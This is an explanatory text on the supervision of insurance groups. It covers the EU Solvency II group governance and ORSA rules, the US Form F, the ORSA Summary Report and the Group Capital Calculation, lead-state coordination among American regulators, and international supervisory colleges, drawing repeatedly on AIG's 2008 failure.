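Article 246(1) applies Solvency II's governance rules for a single insurer to groups "mutatis mutandis" ("with the necessary changes"), but does not list the changes. EIOPA's guidelines use the same phrase to apply the solo ORSA guidelines to the group ORSA, although they add several guidelines specifically for groups.

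The phrase saved the drafters from writing a second rulebook, but it made some rules hard to apply to groups. For example, the rules for a single insurer give duties to its board. If a group has a listed holding company at the top, a second holding company that manages the insurers, and five insurers at the bottom, it is unclear which board is the group's board. The European Commission found legal uncertainty about which body this is and what it is responsible for.

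A subsidiary's board can also face conflicting objectives. It must ensure that the subsidiary's governance suits the subsidiary and is consistent with the group's. A limit on property investments might be sensible for the whole group but far too high for a small subsidiary whose customers could all ask for their money at short notice. Applying the group's policy unchanged could then harm the company the board is responsible for.

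Vague rules are also harder to enforce. A supervisor can impose extra capital on a group whose governance departs significantly from the requirements, but it must first establish what those requirements are. Some national authorities wrote their own rules or guidance to fill the gaps.

Solvency II offers groups a more centralised option, in which the parent's risk management also covers its subsidiaries. The European Commission reported in 2019 that no group was using it and that groups saw no clear benefit in applying. The subsidiaries would still have to meet their own capital requirements and remain responsible for their own governance. They would also have to treat the parent's work as outsourcing and follow all the rules that apply to an outside supplier.

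### What changes in January 2027

Directive (EU) 2025/2 kept "mutatis mutandis" but added more specific rules for groups, which member states must apply from 30 January 2027. The board of the ultimate parent in the EU will be ultimately responsible for the group's compliance, and each insurer's board will remain responsible for its own company. If the same people hold senior roles in the parent and a subsidiary, the group will have to separate their responsibilities at the two levels.

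This settles which board is the group's board. Subsidiaries still face a conflict, because the parent will have to make sure that their written policies are consistent with the group's. Groups must try to prevent conflicts of interest and manage those they can't prevent, which leaves much to the judgment of the people involved.

The group ORSA will have to cover at least all the group's insurance activities and its material non-insurance activities, along with the risks they create and how those risks depend on one another. EIOPA's guidelines already call for most of this, so a group that follows them may not have to change much. The directive itself will now require it.

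The revision also adds to Article 45, and the additions apply to groups through Article 246. Insurers will have to analyse economic and market developments, and whether they can pay their debts on time, even under stress. Paying debts on time was AIG's immediate problem in September 2008. Insurers with material exposure to climate change will also have to analyse at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2°C and one with significantly more. Small and non-complex insurers are exempt from the climate scenarios and may carry out their ORSA every two years.

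If its supervisor asks, an insurer will also have to consider whether its own activities could create risks for the financial system. Before asking a subsidiary to do this, a supervisor has to check whether the group already does this analysis and covers the subsidiary's particular circumstances.

The European Union did not change the rules on the single ORSA document, but it did let group plans replace subsidiaries' plans for managing liquidity, which is the ability to find cash when needed. The head of a group will have to write a liquidity plan, and a subsidiary whose needs it covers won't have to write its own unless its supervisor finds a specific weakness and demands one. Article 246(4) still gives no such exemption for the ORSA. A group will also be able to combine its regular supervisory reports, again with separate information for each subsidiary, but it can lose this permission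 if national supervisors find the combined report unsatisfactory.

Group supervisors will gain stronger powers over holding companies, which often have the duty to assess the group under Article 246(4). They will be able to suspend a holding company's votes in its insurers, impose penalties, make it sell holdings or temporarily give its group duties to another company. If the ultimate parent is outside the EU and its home supervision is not equivalent, supervisors may also require an EU holding company where the European insurers have no common parent in the EU, or make one of those insurers responsible for group compliance.

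EIOPA (2026) announced on 15 July that it had delivered all the legal instruments the review required. These include its *Final Report on revised Guidelines on group solvency* (2026), which will replace the 2015 version when the new rules take effect. EIOPA has also consulted on deleting about 83 of 294 other guidelines, including some on the ORSA and governance, because it thinks they are redundant or that insurers already follow them routinely. The Actuarial Association of Europe objected that practice may be consistent only because the guidelines exist, and that national supervisors could diverge without them (Hadjistyllis, 2026, *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*).

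## What must an American insurance group report about its own risks?

An American insurance group may have to send its regulators three annual documents about the group as a whole. Form F covers risks from the insurer's affiliates. The ORSA Summary Report describes the insurers' own assessment of their risks and capital. The Group Capital Calculation measures the group's capital on a standard basis. All three come from the NAIC's model laws.

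### Form F

In 2010 the NAIC added a requirement for an annual enterprise risk report to its model holding company act, with a template, Form F, in the accompanying regulation. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Practical Considerations in Completing and Using Form F Effectively and Efficiently* (2018), regulators were responding to the group and contagion risks that emerged in the financial crisis. Since January 2016 a state has had to adopt both the act and the regulation to keep its NAIC accreditation, which other states rely on when they let an insurer's home state supervise it.

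The ultimate controlling person files Form F confidentially with the lead state, whose regulator coordinates the group's supervision. An insurer might know little about a sister company's business, but the person at the top controls both. At AIG, the parent company would have had to file the form.

The report must identify risks within the group that could pose "enterprise risk" to the insurer. The model act defines this as any activity, circumstance or event involving an affiliate that, "if not remedied promptly, is likely to have a material adverse effect" on the financial condition or liquidity of the insurer or its group as a whole. What a group reports depends largely on how it interprets each part of this definition.

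The phrase "involving an affiliate" covers risks involving the group's other companies, whether or not they sell insurance. It excludes a storm that hurts only the insurer's own business. Read literally, it also excludes the failure of an outside supplier.

The phrase "if not remedied promptly" is more troublesome because a group that believes it has a risk under control can conclude that it has nothing to report, although regulators may want to judge the controls for themselves.

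The word "likely" in the definition of enterprise risk excludes disasters that managers consider improbable. The definition therefore depends on the group's own estimate of likelihood, and is weakest when that estimate is wrong. In 2006, for example, AIG's managers could honestly have decided that the credit default swaps were not an enterprise risk, because they thought losses on them were close to impossible.

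Under the act, an effect is material if it would reduce the insurer's capital to the level at which the insurer must give its regulator a recovery plan, or would leave the insurer in hazardous financial condition. The group must use its own judgement about whether lesser effects are material.

The last part of the definition covers serious harm to the group even if the insurers' own capital is safe, and it covers a shortage of cash as well as a loss. AIG is an example of both, because its parent was running out of cash while its regulated insurers still held plenty.

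### What goes into the report

The NAIC's *Form F Enterprise Risk Report* (2011) lists ten areas that could produce enterprise risk. The filer has to provide information, to the best of its knowledge and belief, about:

- material developments in strategy, internal audit findings, compliance or risk management
- purchases and sales of insurers, and moves of insurance or financial companies within the group
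- changes in shareholdings of 10 percent or more of the votes
- investigations, regulatory activity or litigation that could significantly affect the group
- the group's business plan and its strategies for the next 12 months
- material concerns that a supervisory college raised in the past year
- the group's capital resources and how it distributes them
- actual or possible downgrades by rating agencies, including discussions that might lead to one
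- guarantees by the parent or other companies, and where the cash would come from if creditors called on them
- anything else material that senior managers think could harm the group

The item on guarantees closely fits AIG's case. A full answer in the summer of 2008 would have listed the parent's guarantee of Financial Products alongside its support for the securities lending pool. A regulator could then have seen that two sets of creditors were relying on the same money. This item also depends less on the managers' view of what is likely, since a guarantee exists whether or not they expect anyone to use it.

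The filer can leave out anything it has already disclosed in the group's annual registration statement. It can also attach its latest filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies, as long as it shows which passages cover which items. A filer based abroad can do the same with its latest public audited accounts. This saves work, but a regulator who receives only public documents gets no information that investors lack.

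A filer that discloses nothing under any of the ten items can comply with the rules in a few lines, but it must state that, to the best of its knowledge and belief, it has identified no enterprise risk that it needs to disclose.

### What regulators thought of the filings

In May 2016 the NAIC asked state insurance departments how well Form F was working, and 36 jurisdictions replied. The NAIC's *Form F Effectiveness Survey Results* (2016) give these ratings:

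| | Very effective or very valuable | Effective or valuable | Somewhat effective or somewhat valuable | Ineffective or not valuable | No filing received yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reporting process | 2 | 1 | 21 | 10 | 2 |
| Value for regulators' analysis | 2 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 2 |

Of the 34 departments that had received a filing, 31 gave the process one of the two lowest ratings. They complained that many groups answered "None" or "No Changes" to the listed items. Other groups supplied long lists of risks that could affect any insurer, without explaining their own exposure. Many larger groups referred to their SEC filings and press releases.

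The most serious complaint was that many filers gave little or no information about companies outside insurance, and often wrote from the insurer's point of view instead of the ultimate controlling person's. Some regulators regarded the risks from these companies as the real reason for having Form F.

Twenty departments thought the definition of enterprise risk was clear enough to make groups report all relevant risks, and 16 did not. Some of the 16 wanted it to mention non-insurance businesses. Others objected to "material", which they thought groups could interpret in different ways, or to "if not remedied promptly". One suggestion was to cover anything that "may" have an adverse effect unless the group effectively mitigates it, which would lower the threshold considerably.

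But unclear wording can't be the whole explanation. Only three departments rated the process effective or very effective, and two had no filings to rate, so at least 15 of the 20 that found the definition clear must still have given the process a low rating. Many groups seem to have treated the report as a formality, as the regulators suspected.

The survey records regulators' opinions and does not test whether Form F revealed or missed any particular danger. It gave the same weight to a department that leads the supervision of many groups as to one that leads none. It also came only months after the accreditation deadline, so some departments had probably seen few filings. Some departments said poor first filings had improved after they talked to the group. Another had pressed for more detail with "varying levels of success".

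Regulators disagreed on how to fix the form. Fifteen departments wanted to add or remove items, while 20 were content with the list. Proposed additions included risks in the group's computer systems and a description of how the group manages risk. Others wanted to merge the ten items into no more than five, or to exempt groups that already file an ORSA report. Several wanted to add a signature page, and one thought it would help establish that the report came from the ultimate controlling person.

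### The 2018 guide

In response, the NAIC drafted an implementation guide in 2017, along with a chart comparing Form F with the ORSA report. Its Group Solvency Issues Working Group adopted the guide in 2018. The guide warns filers against stating that they have found no enterprise risks. It also gives examples of information regulators find useful, lists each state's due date and includes a sample certification.

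According to the guide, a group might ask for a waiver if it already files an ORSA report for the ultimate controlling person that covers all enterprise risks, or if it is small and has a simple structure.

These remedies match the complaints closely, but the guide is not binding. A group can still read the definition narrowly and file a statement that it has found no risks. In September 2018 the American Academy of Actuaries held a webinar on Form F, with an NAIC manager among the presenters. According to the slides, filings still often cited public information, and some companies reported only the risks they felt they had not mitigated. The webinar came too soon to show whether the guide worked, and the slides gave the presenters' impression rather than a count. But they suggest that the phrase "if not remedied promptly" was still limiting what regulators learned.

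### Which companies the ORSA report covers

The ORSA Summary Report comes from a separate 2012 model act. Fourteen departments in the 2016 survey could compare it with Form F, and most found much more detail about individual risks in the ORSA reports. Several added that neither document assessed non-insurance risks in detail beyond general "market risks".

An insurer doesn't have to file an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment summary report if it writes less than $500 million of premiums a year and its group writes less than $1 billion, although a regulator can still demand one if there is cause for concern. For an exempt insurer, Form F may be the regulator's only regular account of material risks in the insurer's own words.

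The NAIC's ORSA Guidance Manual (2025) sets out the detailed expectations. One of the assessment's two main goals is to add a group-level view to regulators' existing view of each company. The report or reports must cover every insurer in a group that is not exempt. The December 2025 edition clarified that this includes captives, which are insurers that a business sets up to insure its own risks.

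In 2016 some filers argued that the ORSA applied only to insurance operations. Under the current manual, non-insurance operations belong in the report if they present material and relevant risks to the insurer. This is still narrower than Form F, which also covers operations that could harm the group as a whole. Suppose an aircraft-leasing affiliate could bankrupt the parent, but the group's insurers have no dealings with the affiliate and don't depend on the parent. The affiliate would belong in Form F, but the group could argue for leaving it out of the ORSA report.

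The 2025 edition also expects groups to consider whether they can service their debts, not only how much they owe. This matters most when the parent has borrowed and relies on dividends from its insurers to make the payments. Each insurer may then look sound even though the parent needs more cash than the insurers can safely send it.

It is still somewhat unclear which companies the report must cover. The assessment of group capital must cover the whole insurance group, but the descriptions of risks and risk management can sometimes cover fewer companies. Missouri's insurance department asked which entities to include and whether the answer differed by section, but NAIC staff left the question for later discussion.

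### Several reports and foreign parents

A group can file one report or several. It might cover its property insurers in one and its life insurers in another if the two businesses manage risk under different frameworks. All the reports go to the lead state. In Europe, by contrast, a group needs permission to combine its insurers' assessments. An American regulator who wants to know how a group-wide stress would affect one insurer may have to ask for it separately.

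Splitting the report makes it easier to miss a danger that two businesses share, as AIG's swaps and securities lending did. The manual reduces this problem by requiring a group-wide capital assessment. The largest international groups must also file a report at the level of the head of the group if an American state is their group-wide supervisor. This report covers all material insurance operations worldwide, and the insurer and the supervisor work out which non-insurance businesses to include.

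If the group-wide supervisor is foreign, the American report can cover only the American insurers, as long as the lead state receives reports on the rest of the group from that supervisor. If the supervisor doesn't provide them, the insurer has to. The lead state can accept a report that the group wrote for a foreign authority if the information is comparable and in English. The lead state should discuss any concerns with the foreign supervisor.

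An American subsidiary may say that it follows its parent's global approach to managing risk. The group must then explain that approach to the lead state, either in the American report or in one covering the foreign business. In a 2025 survey about the manual, one respondent asked how much explanation would be enough. Another pointed out that capital models in Bermuda, Canada and the United Kingdom may cover only 12 months, while American regulators expect projections over a three-to-five-year business plan. The NAIC did not resolve either issue.

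For these groups, Form F and the ORSA report can cover different companies and go to different regulators. The American Academy of Actuaries illustrated this with a hypothetical international group whose ultimate controlling person also owned businesses other than the insurance business. In that example, regulators were more likely to learn about those other businesses from Form F.

### The risk officer's signature

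The chief risk officer, or another executive who oversees risk management, must sign the ORSA report. The signer attests, to the best of their belief and knowledge, that the insurer applies the process described in the report and that its board or a board committee has received a copy.

This makes a named person responsible for saying that the process exists in practice. It does not certify that the risk estimates are right or that the report includes every important risk. One respondent to the 2025 survey noted that companies had recently filed reports without this confirmation, so the NAIC drafted sample wording for the next edition.

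### The 2026 dispute over capital

The NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee August 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) reproduce the 25 responses to the 2025 survey, which came from insurers, trade associations, regulators and NAIC staff. One respondent had seen filers remove significant information because the manual called for a "high-level summary". Another complained that regulators wanted detailed figures that the company did not use to manage its risks. Health insurers' reports reportedly ranged from a few pages to more than 500, and their length did not always reflect the size or complexity of the business.

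The most contested proposal, in a draft that the NAIC published for comment in June 2026, would have an insurer summarise the capital allocated to each category of material risk, both now and over its business plan. Diversification makes this difficult.

Suppose a group would need 60 of capital to cover investment losses alone and 80 to cover insurance claims alone. If the two risks are unrelated and the group combines them with the formula from the European example, it needs √(60² + 80²) = 100, which is 40 less than the sum of the two amounts. The group then has to decide how to divide the 100.

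| Method | Investments | Claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the total in proportion to the separate needs | 43 | 57 | 100 |
| Measure how much less capital the group would need without each risk | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Measure how fast the total rises as each risk grows | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Investments account for 20, 36 or 43 of the capital, depending on the method. The method in the middle row leaves 40 of the total unallocated.

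The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, wanted the NAIC to postpone or substantially revise the proposal. Its letter is in the papers for the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026). The ACLI argued that some life insurers manage risk and capital under separate frameworks, so the categories may not match. Life insurance contracts also last a long time, and an allocation would have to reflect reinsurance, hedging and diversification. Companies usually plan for their total capital needs, so the ACLI thought dividing the total among risks would be artificial. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), which represents property and casualty insurers, raised similar objections.

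Mike Yanacheak of Iowa, one of the regulators leading the revision, replied that insurers could still choose their own measure of capital. Such measures generally assess risks separately and then combine them, allowing for diversification. He thought regulators could judge a group's capital much better if they knew which risks required that capital.

The example supports part of each argument. The split depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of method. But suppose that a year later the group needs 80 for investments and 60 for claims. The total is still 100, although the group has become much more exposed to financial markets. Any of the three methods would show the change if the group used it each year, but the total alone would not. An approximate breakdown can therefore be useful, though this doesn't answer the complaint about the cost of producing it.

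Regulators accepted part of what the insurers wanted. The list of changes in the draft put to the vote no longer refers to capital "allocated" to each risk. It calls for a summary of how each category of risk contributes to the overall calculation, which is close to the wording the trade associations suggested. But the ACLI had wanted this to apply only to insurers that already use such a breakdown internally, and NAMIC had wanted it to be optional. Under the listed changes, an assessment still "should" present the summary, with no exception for insurers that don't use such a breakdown.

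The ACLI repeated its concerns at the meeting on 23 July 2026, but both groups of regulators responsible for the manual adopted the changes unanimously. Their parent committee adopted the working group's report on 14 August. The changes are for the December 2026 edition, and under the manual's rules they take effect on 1 January 2027 if the NAIC's wider membership also adopts them.

The new edition also covers filing dates. Insurers must file by their state's date if it has set one, and regulators would like the report early enough to read it with their annual analysis of the whole holding company. UnitedHealth Group and NAMIC preferred to keep the timing tied to each insurer's planning cycle. Forvis Mazars' *July 2026 NAIC-Related Activity* (2026) lists filing dates and capital allocation among the points still in dispute, and reports that work on the 2027 manual is due to begin in September.

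### The Group Capital Calculation

An ORSA report contains the insurer's own view of how much capital it needs, so regulators can't easily compare one group with another. In 2020 the NAIC added a uniform measure for all groups, the Group Capital Calculation, to the same model act and regulation that contain Form F. The calculation builds on the capital figures that insurers already report under American rules and includes the group's other companies, even those outside insurance. It resembles the European method of adding up companies' separate requirements more than the one based on consolidated accounts.

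The United States also uses the Group Capital Calculation to apply the Aggregation Method, the alternative it developed to the IAIS's Insurance Capital Standard for internationally active groups. The IAIS has accepted the method as a basis for implementing its standard.

An NAIC working group then reviewed whether American group supervision was adequate for implementing the standard. According to Mondaq's *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026), the working group called the American framework a robust basis for doing so in its draft review, but proposed changes to both the calculation and the ORSA. One of these changes appears in the new manual, which names the Group Capital Calculation as an appropriate way to report regulatory capital at the head of an internationally active group. The ACLI had asked for wording that made it one option among several. Further changes may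 follow, because in July the NAIC was considering feedback from the IAIS on the Aggregation Method.

| Filing | What it covers | Who files it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form F | Risks involving any affiliate that could seriously harm the insurer or the group | The ultimate controlling person | The lead state |
| ORSA Summary Report | Every insurer in the group, and non-insurance operations that pose material risks to the insurers | The insurer, in one or more reports for the group | The lead state, the insurer's home state on request, and the insurer's board or a board committee |
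| Group Capital Calculation | The capital of the whole group on a standard basis, including companies outside insurance | The ultimate controlling person | The lead state |

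## How do American states agree on one regulator for a group?

An American insurer may sell policies in all 50 states, but the state where it is domiciled (its domestic state) carries out most of the checks on its solvency. A group with insurers domiciled in five states therefore has five domestic regulators. Under the NAIC's model act, each can examine its own insurer's affiliates, including the parent. All five could ask the parent about the same guarantee, or each could assume that another had already asked.

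To avoid this, the domestic regulators agree on a lead state, which coordinates their work and deals with the group's senior managers. The arrangement relies on consent, because one state's commissioner cannot give orders to another's.

### Choosing the lead state

The procedure is in the NAIC's *Financial Analysis Handbook*, a manual for state insurance departments. In October 2022 the NAIC's *Financial Analysis Solvency Tools (E) Working Group* (2022) considered revised chapters on group supervision, and NAIC minutes record that it adopted them unanimously. A majority of the domestic states must agree on the lead state, although in practice they have generally reached a consensus. They consider:

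- which state has the insurer or affiliate with the most direct premiums
- where the highest insurance company in the group is domiciled
- where the group has its main offices or largest operations
- what the regulators know about particular kinds of business
- how the affiliates reinsure one another or otherwise do business together

The lead state must also have NAIC accreditation. The factors for choosing it have no weights or order of priority. If a group's largest insurer is in Texas, the highest insurer in its corporate structure is in Ohio and its head office is in New York, all three states would have a reasonable claim to lead. The majority seems to be counted by state, regardless of the size of each state's insurers, so three states with small subsidiaries could outvote one with most of the premiums.

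The NAIC's *Public Lead State Report* lists the lead state for every group with more than one American insurer, so groups can look up where to file Form F.

### What the lead state does for the others

The lead state has to understand the whole group, including the companies that sell no insurance, and work out what risks each one poses to the insurers. It reviews the group's filings, meets its managers and assesses its profits, debts, liquidity and overall financial condition. It puts the results in a Group Profile Summary, along with a plan for supervising the group. Under the NAIC handbook, the other affected states should have this summary by 31 October.

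The other states can rely on the lead state's analysis, but each must record by 31 December how the group affects its own insurer. The handbook also encourages them to tell the lead state about any material risk it may have missed.

The NAIC's *Financial Analysis Solvency Tools (E) Working Group Exposure Drafts* (2026), open for comment until 31 August 2026, would add an optional review of cybersecurity across the group to the lead state's checks. Analysts would consider how much the insurers rely on cloud providers and other suppliers, affiliated or not. The review would give the lead state a reason to ask the group about its dependence on an outside supplier, but no power over that supplier.

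Under this arrangement, states mostly coordinate rather than delegate. The NAIC does not intend it to change any state's authority. Deferring to the lead state is a "best practice", but the NAIC wants states to follow it in virtually all cases. In particular, the other states should generally not question the parent themselves or have their local insurer pass on their questions.

| Matter | Lead state | Each insurer's domestic state |
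|---|---|---|
| Form F, the ORSA report and other group filings | Reviews them and follows up with the group | Uses the lead state's conclusions |
| Questions for the parent | Asks them on behalf of all the states | Sends its questions through the lead state |
| Targeted examination of the group | Decides whether to hold one | Should accept that decision, and may lend staff |
| Purchase of an insurer | Shares what it knows about the group | Approves or rejects the purchase |
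| Extraordinary dividends and material deals with affiliates | Shares what it knows about the group | Approves or rejects them |
| Sanctions against an insurer | Should hear about them in advance | Decides whether to impose them |

Statutes also assign the lead state some of its tasks. Under FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 27. Insurance § 27-1-4.1-8*, the lead state's commissioner reviews the annual governance disclosure that an insurer submits as a member of a group, and makes any requests for more information. The statute relies on the handbook's procedures to identify the lead state, so an informal agreement among regulators can have legal consequences.

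### One filing, from the parent to a non-lead state

Suppose Ohio is the lead state for a group that also owns an insurer in Texas. The parent discloses in its Form F that it has guaranteed the debts of an affiliate that leases aircraft.

Ohio's analyst reads the form alongside the group's annual registration statement. If creditors called on the guarantee, the parent might need cash from its insurers, so the analyst records the risk in the Group Profile Summary. Texas should receive the summary by the end of October. If the form raised a concern about the Texas insurer alone, Ohio would have to tell Texas in a timely manner.

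Texas's analyst then works out what the guarantee means for the Texas insurer, sends any questions for the parent through Ohio, and updates the insurer's own profile by the end of December. If the parent later asks the insurer for an extraordinary dividend, the request goes to Texas, which can refuse it even if Ohio has no objection. But Texas should contact Ohio before taking regulatory action against the insurer.

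Texas routinely receives only Ohio's summary, so it may never learn of a risk that Ohio's analyst overlooks or considers immaterial. If the parent files in May, Texas may also have to wait five months for the summary. The annual cycle could reveal a dangerous guarantee before a crisis, but during a crisis as fast as AIG's, the regulators would have to talk to one another directly.

State regulators share these documents under the NAIC's Master Information Sharing and Confidentiality Agreement, which commits them to keeping the documents confidential. The lead state decides how to share information with the other states. In the NAIC's experience, briefings that the lead state arranges with the group's managers have worked best. Secrecy matters because rumours can make an insurer's problems worse. According to the NAIC's *Financial Analysis Handbook* (2026), if outsiders learn that regulators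 plan to act, customers may cancel their policies or the insurer may be unable to buy reinsurance.

### Coordinated examinations

Most states must examine each insurer on site at least once every three to five years. If six insurers in a group use the same claims software, six state departments could each test it. Under the NAIC's *Financial Analysis Handbook ComFrame* (2022), the states identify the systems the insurers share and test each system once, and every state relies on the result. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but any mistake in the shared test affects every state. The states can also review governance and risk management for the group as a whole. They use a shared electronic system to announce and coordinate examinations of multistate insurers.

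The lead state can also call for a targeted examination of a risk that lies outside the insurers or is common to all of them. Examiners usually report their findings only to other regulators. If they see a practice the group should change, they may write to its managers, and the department's analysts often check later whether the managers have acted.

A targeted examination can cover an affiliate that sells no insurance, but the NAIC does not expect this to be common. A lead state could now use one to examine a company like AIG Financial Products, although it might have seen no reason to do so in 2006.

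### A state commissioner as group-wide supervisor

If a group operates only in the United States and owns no bank, its lead state is also its group-wide supervisor. For an internationally active group with American operations, the model act requires a single group-wide supervisor, who can be a state commissioner or a foreign regulator.

The choice of regulator depends partly on the location of the group's executive offices, the insurers at the top of its corporate structure, and the insurers with the largest share of its premiums, assets or debts. A commissioner also considers whether a foreign regulator already supervises the group under an adequate system, and whether that regulator would cooperate in return. Indiana's statute, available on FindLaw, includes these factors.

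Before subjecting an international group to group-wide supervision, the commissioner must give reasons to the insurer and its ultimate controlling person and allow them at least 30 days to provide more information. The commissioner can then:

- assess whether managers have identified the material risks to the group's insurers and have reasonable safeguards in place
- request information about governance, risk management, capital and material deals within the group from any member under the commissioner's supervision
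- make agreements with the group's companies and other regulators about the commissioner's role, including how to resolve disputes
- have the group take reasonable measures to recognise and reduce enterprise risks to its insurers

Under the last power, the commissioner can compel measures only "through the authority of the regulatory officials" where the group's members are domiciled. If a commissioner in Iowa wanted a French subsidiary to change how it manages risk, the French supervisor would have to give the order. According to the slides in *Supervisory cooperation and collaboration and crisis management* (2017), European group-wide supervisors have "significantly more decision-making capacity". For example, they can approve a single ORSA document over a host supervisor's objections.

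An American group-wide supervisor also sets up the group's supervisory college. If the group-wide supervisor is foreign, the American lead state should ideally be able to leave some of the work to that supervisor. The lead state may have to do part of the group analysis itself if it cannot get the information it needs.

### Groups that own a bank

A lead state has no authority over an affiliate, such as a bank, that has another regulator. It must still understand the risks the bank poses to the insurers and plan how to contact the bank's regulator if something goes wrong.

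The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies of savings banks on a consolidated basis, even if they are mainly insurance groups. The OTS had this role at AIG. After the crisis, the Federal Reserve also became responsible for other financial groups that a federal council designates for its supervision. When the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed these arrangements in late 2014, the Federal Reserve's consolidated supervision covered groups with around 30 percent of American premiums, according to the IMF's *Detailed Assessment of Observance on Insurance Core Principles* (2015). That share changes when a group sells its bank or loses its designation.

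The IMF thought the Federal Reserve had brought more attention to governance and risk management across these groups. The Federal Reserve also examined them more often than the states did. But protecting policyholders was not one of its objectives, and the IMF saw a potential conflict in times of stress. If the parent wanted cash from an insurer to support its savings bank, the Federal Reserve might welcome the transfer, while the insurer's domestic state could block it as an extraordinary dividend.

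### How well the system works

The IMF found that the United States had a "reasonable level of observance" of the international principles for insurance supervision, observing 8 of the 26 principles, largely observing 13 and partly observing 5. It described lead-state supervision as still developing and the regulatory system as "complex and fragmented". The assessors visited only two state departments, New York and Massachusetts, and otherwise relied heavily on the NAIC's own processes, so their findings are better evidence of how the system is designed than of how a typical lead state performs.

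The NAIC has two checks of its own on state regulators. Its Financial Analysis Working Group, which had 18 senior members at the time of the IMF's review, discusses reports on about 1,600 nationally significant insurers that hold 85 percent of the market. Members challenge the domestic regulator's analysis and response, but that regulator remains responsible for any action. The NAIC also accredits state insurance departments, and independent reviewers examine each department's laws, practices and staffing every five years. All 50 states had passed by the time of the IMF's review, which suggests that every department meets a minimum standard but cannot show which lead states are better than others.

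The main criticism is that the system depends on the consent of departments with uneven resources. Every other state relies on the lead state's analysis, so a weak lead department also weakens supervision of insurers in other states. Yet the factors for choosing the lead state do not include the size of its department's staff or budget.

In *Insurance Supervision and Regulation*, a follow-up review, the IMF (2020) objected that governors could dismiss some commissioners at will and that state governments controlled insurance departments' budgets and pay. It recommended that commissioners have secure terms of office and that states give the departments all the money they collect from insurers for supervision. It also recommended better-coordinated teams for large insurance groups.

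The NAIC's guidelines suggest paying a senior financial analyst $77,000 to $123,000, adjusted for local conditions. A department that lacks staff or expertise can hire contractors, but the handbook warns it to consider the long-term effects of not keeping enough qualified employees. If a contractor does the main supervisory review of a group's analysis, a qualified employee must also review the Group Profile Summary.

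State regulators see the lack of central authority as protection. Each state keeps the power to protect its own policyholders, so a domestic regulator can still act if the lead state is slow or mistaken. State regulators also point to peer review and their long experience of working together. American authorities told the IMF in the U.S. Treasury's *2020 USA FSAP ICP Self Assessment* (2019) that the system had evolved since its first review in 2010.

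A domestic regulator's power to act independently is a safeguard, and it would have mattered at AIG if the parent had tried to take too much money out of its insurers. But the regulator has to notice a problem before it can use that power, and it is less likely to notice if it has come to rely on the lead state's analysis.

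## How does a supervisory college work?

American states have similar insurance laws, a common association and a standard agreement for sharing confidential documents. Supervisors in different countries may have none of these, and each sees only part of a cross-border group. They coordinate mainly through supervisory colleges. A college has no legal powers of its own, so it can't license or fine an insurer, or order one to raise capital.

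The IAIS sets the international standard for insurers in *ICP 25 Supervisory Cooperation and Coordination*, and its *Application Paper on Supervisory Colleges* (2021) explains how to apply the standard. The paper distinguishes a college from its meetings because the members are supposed to stay in contact all year. The NAIC's *Supervisory Colleges* describes colleges more narrowly, as joint meetings of regulators with company officials.

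### Which groups must have a college

An internationally active insurance group, meaning one that meets the IAIS's tests for foreign business and size, must have a supervisory college. For the size test, supervisors average the group's figures over three years. The group must also be active in at least three jurisdictions, and the IAIS counts the United States as one jurisdiction but each EU member state separately. A group that sells only in Belgium, France and Luxembourg might therefore qualify. An insurer that sells in all 50 US states but nowhere else doesn't, however large it is.

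The group-wide supervisor can depart from these criteria in limited circumstances if it documents its reasons. Suppose a group writes $12 billion of premiums, of which $1.4 billion, or about 12 percent, comes from abroad. The foreign currencies then lose a fifth of their value, which cuts the foreign share to 9.6 percent, just below the 10 percent minimum. If the fall looks temporary, the supervisor can keep treating the group as internationally active. It can also treat a group this way if a host supervisor asks because the group is important in the host's market, or if the group has split itself up to avoid the criteria. It can exempt a group whose foreign business exceeds 10 percent in total but is negligible in each country. Supervisors should review these decisions at least every three years.

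Some jurisdictions have written the criteria into their own rules. The Florida Administrative Code, for example, contains a nearly identical test. In October 2026 the IAIS's *Register of IAIGs* (2026) listed 61 internationally active groups, with group-wide supervisors in 19 jurisdictions. American state regulators lead the supervision of 13 of the groups, including AIG, whose group-wide supervisor is now New York's Department of Financial Services.

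For any other cross-border group, the supervisors decide together whether a college is worthwhile. The IAIS suggests considering one if the group has large and risky dealings across borders, could disrupt the markets it operates in, or has a significant market share in more than one jurisdiction. Supervisors who decide against a college should reconsider from time to time, and whenever the group changes significantly.

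### Choosing the group-wide supervisor

The supervisors also have to agree on who leads. They first consider the home supervisor of the company at the head of the group. If several supervisors have a claim, they compare where the board and senior managers are likely to meet, where managers make the main business decisions, where the group underwrites its main risks and where it has its largest balance sheet. They also compare the candidates' resources, skills and legal powers. For an internationally active group, the supervisors should consider which of them would have direct power over the company at its head.

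A group-wide supervisor can be outside the country where the company is incorporated or has its head office. Prudential plc is incorporated in England, but the IAIS register lists Hong Kong's Insurance Authority as its group-wide supervisor. Fairfax Financial has its head office in Toronto, and its group-wide supervisor is Delaware's insurance department.

The group-wide supervisor normally chairs the college. This supervisor combines information from the others, assesses the group's capital, risk concentrations and internal transactions, and looks for gaps in supervision. Under the standard, it is "ultimately responsible" for effective group-wide supervision, even though it may have no authority over the group's foreign subsidiaries.

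### One annual cycle

Suppose a Japanese group owns insurers in the United States, Spain and a small island state, and Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) is the group-wide supervisor. The island insurer brings in 1 percent of the group's premiums but sells a third of all policies on the island.

With the other supervisors' help, the FSA first maps the group by listing its legal entities and deciding which fall under group supervision. If it excludes an entity, it should explain why at the college's first meeting. It updates the map in later years as the group buys, sells or reorganises companies.

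An inclusive college has a seat for each supervisor responsible for an insurer or an important branch in the group, and can also admit supervisors of important companies outside insurance. A tiered college splits the work, for example between a global college and regional ones. Some group-wide supervisors set up a core college for the supervisors of the companies that matter most to the group or to their local markets. The island supervisor's best argument for a seat in the core college is its insurer's importance to the local market, since the insurer makes up very little of the group's accounts. If the island supervisor has a place only in the wider college, the FSA should still keep it informed of the core college's discussions.

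Large colleges make frank discussion difficult. AIG had 400 or more supervisors, and even a quarter of them would have struggled to speak openly in one meeting.

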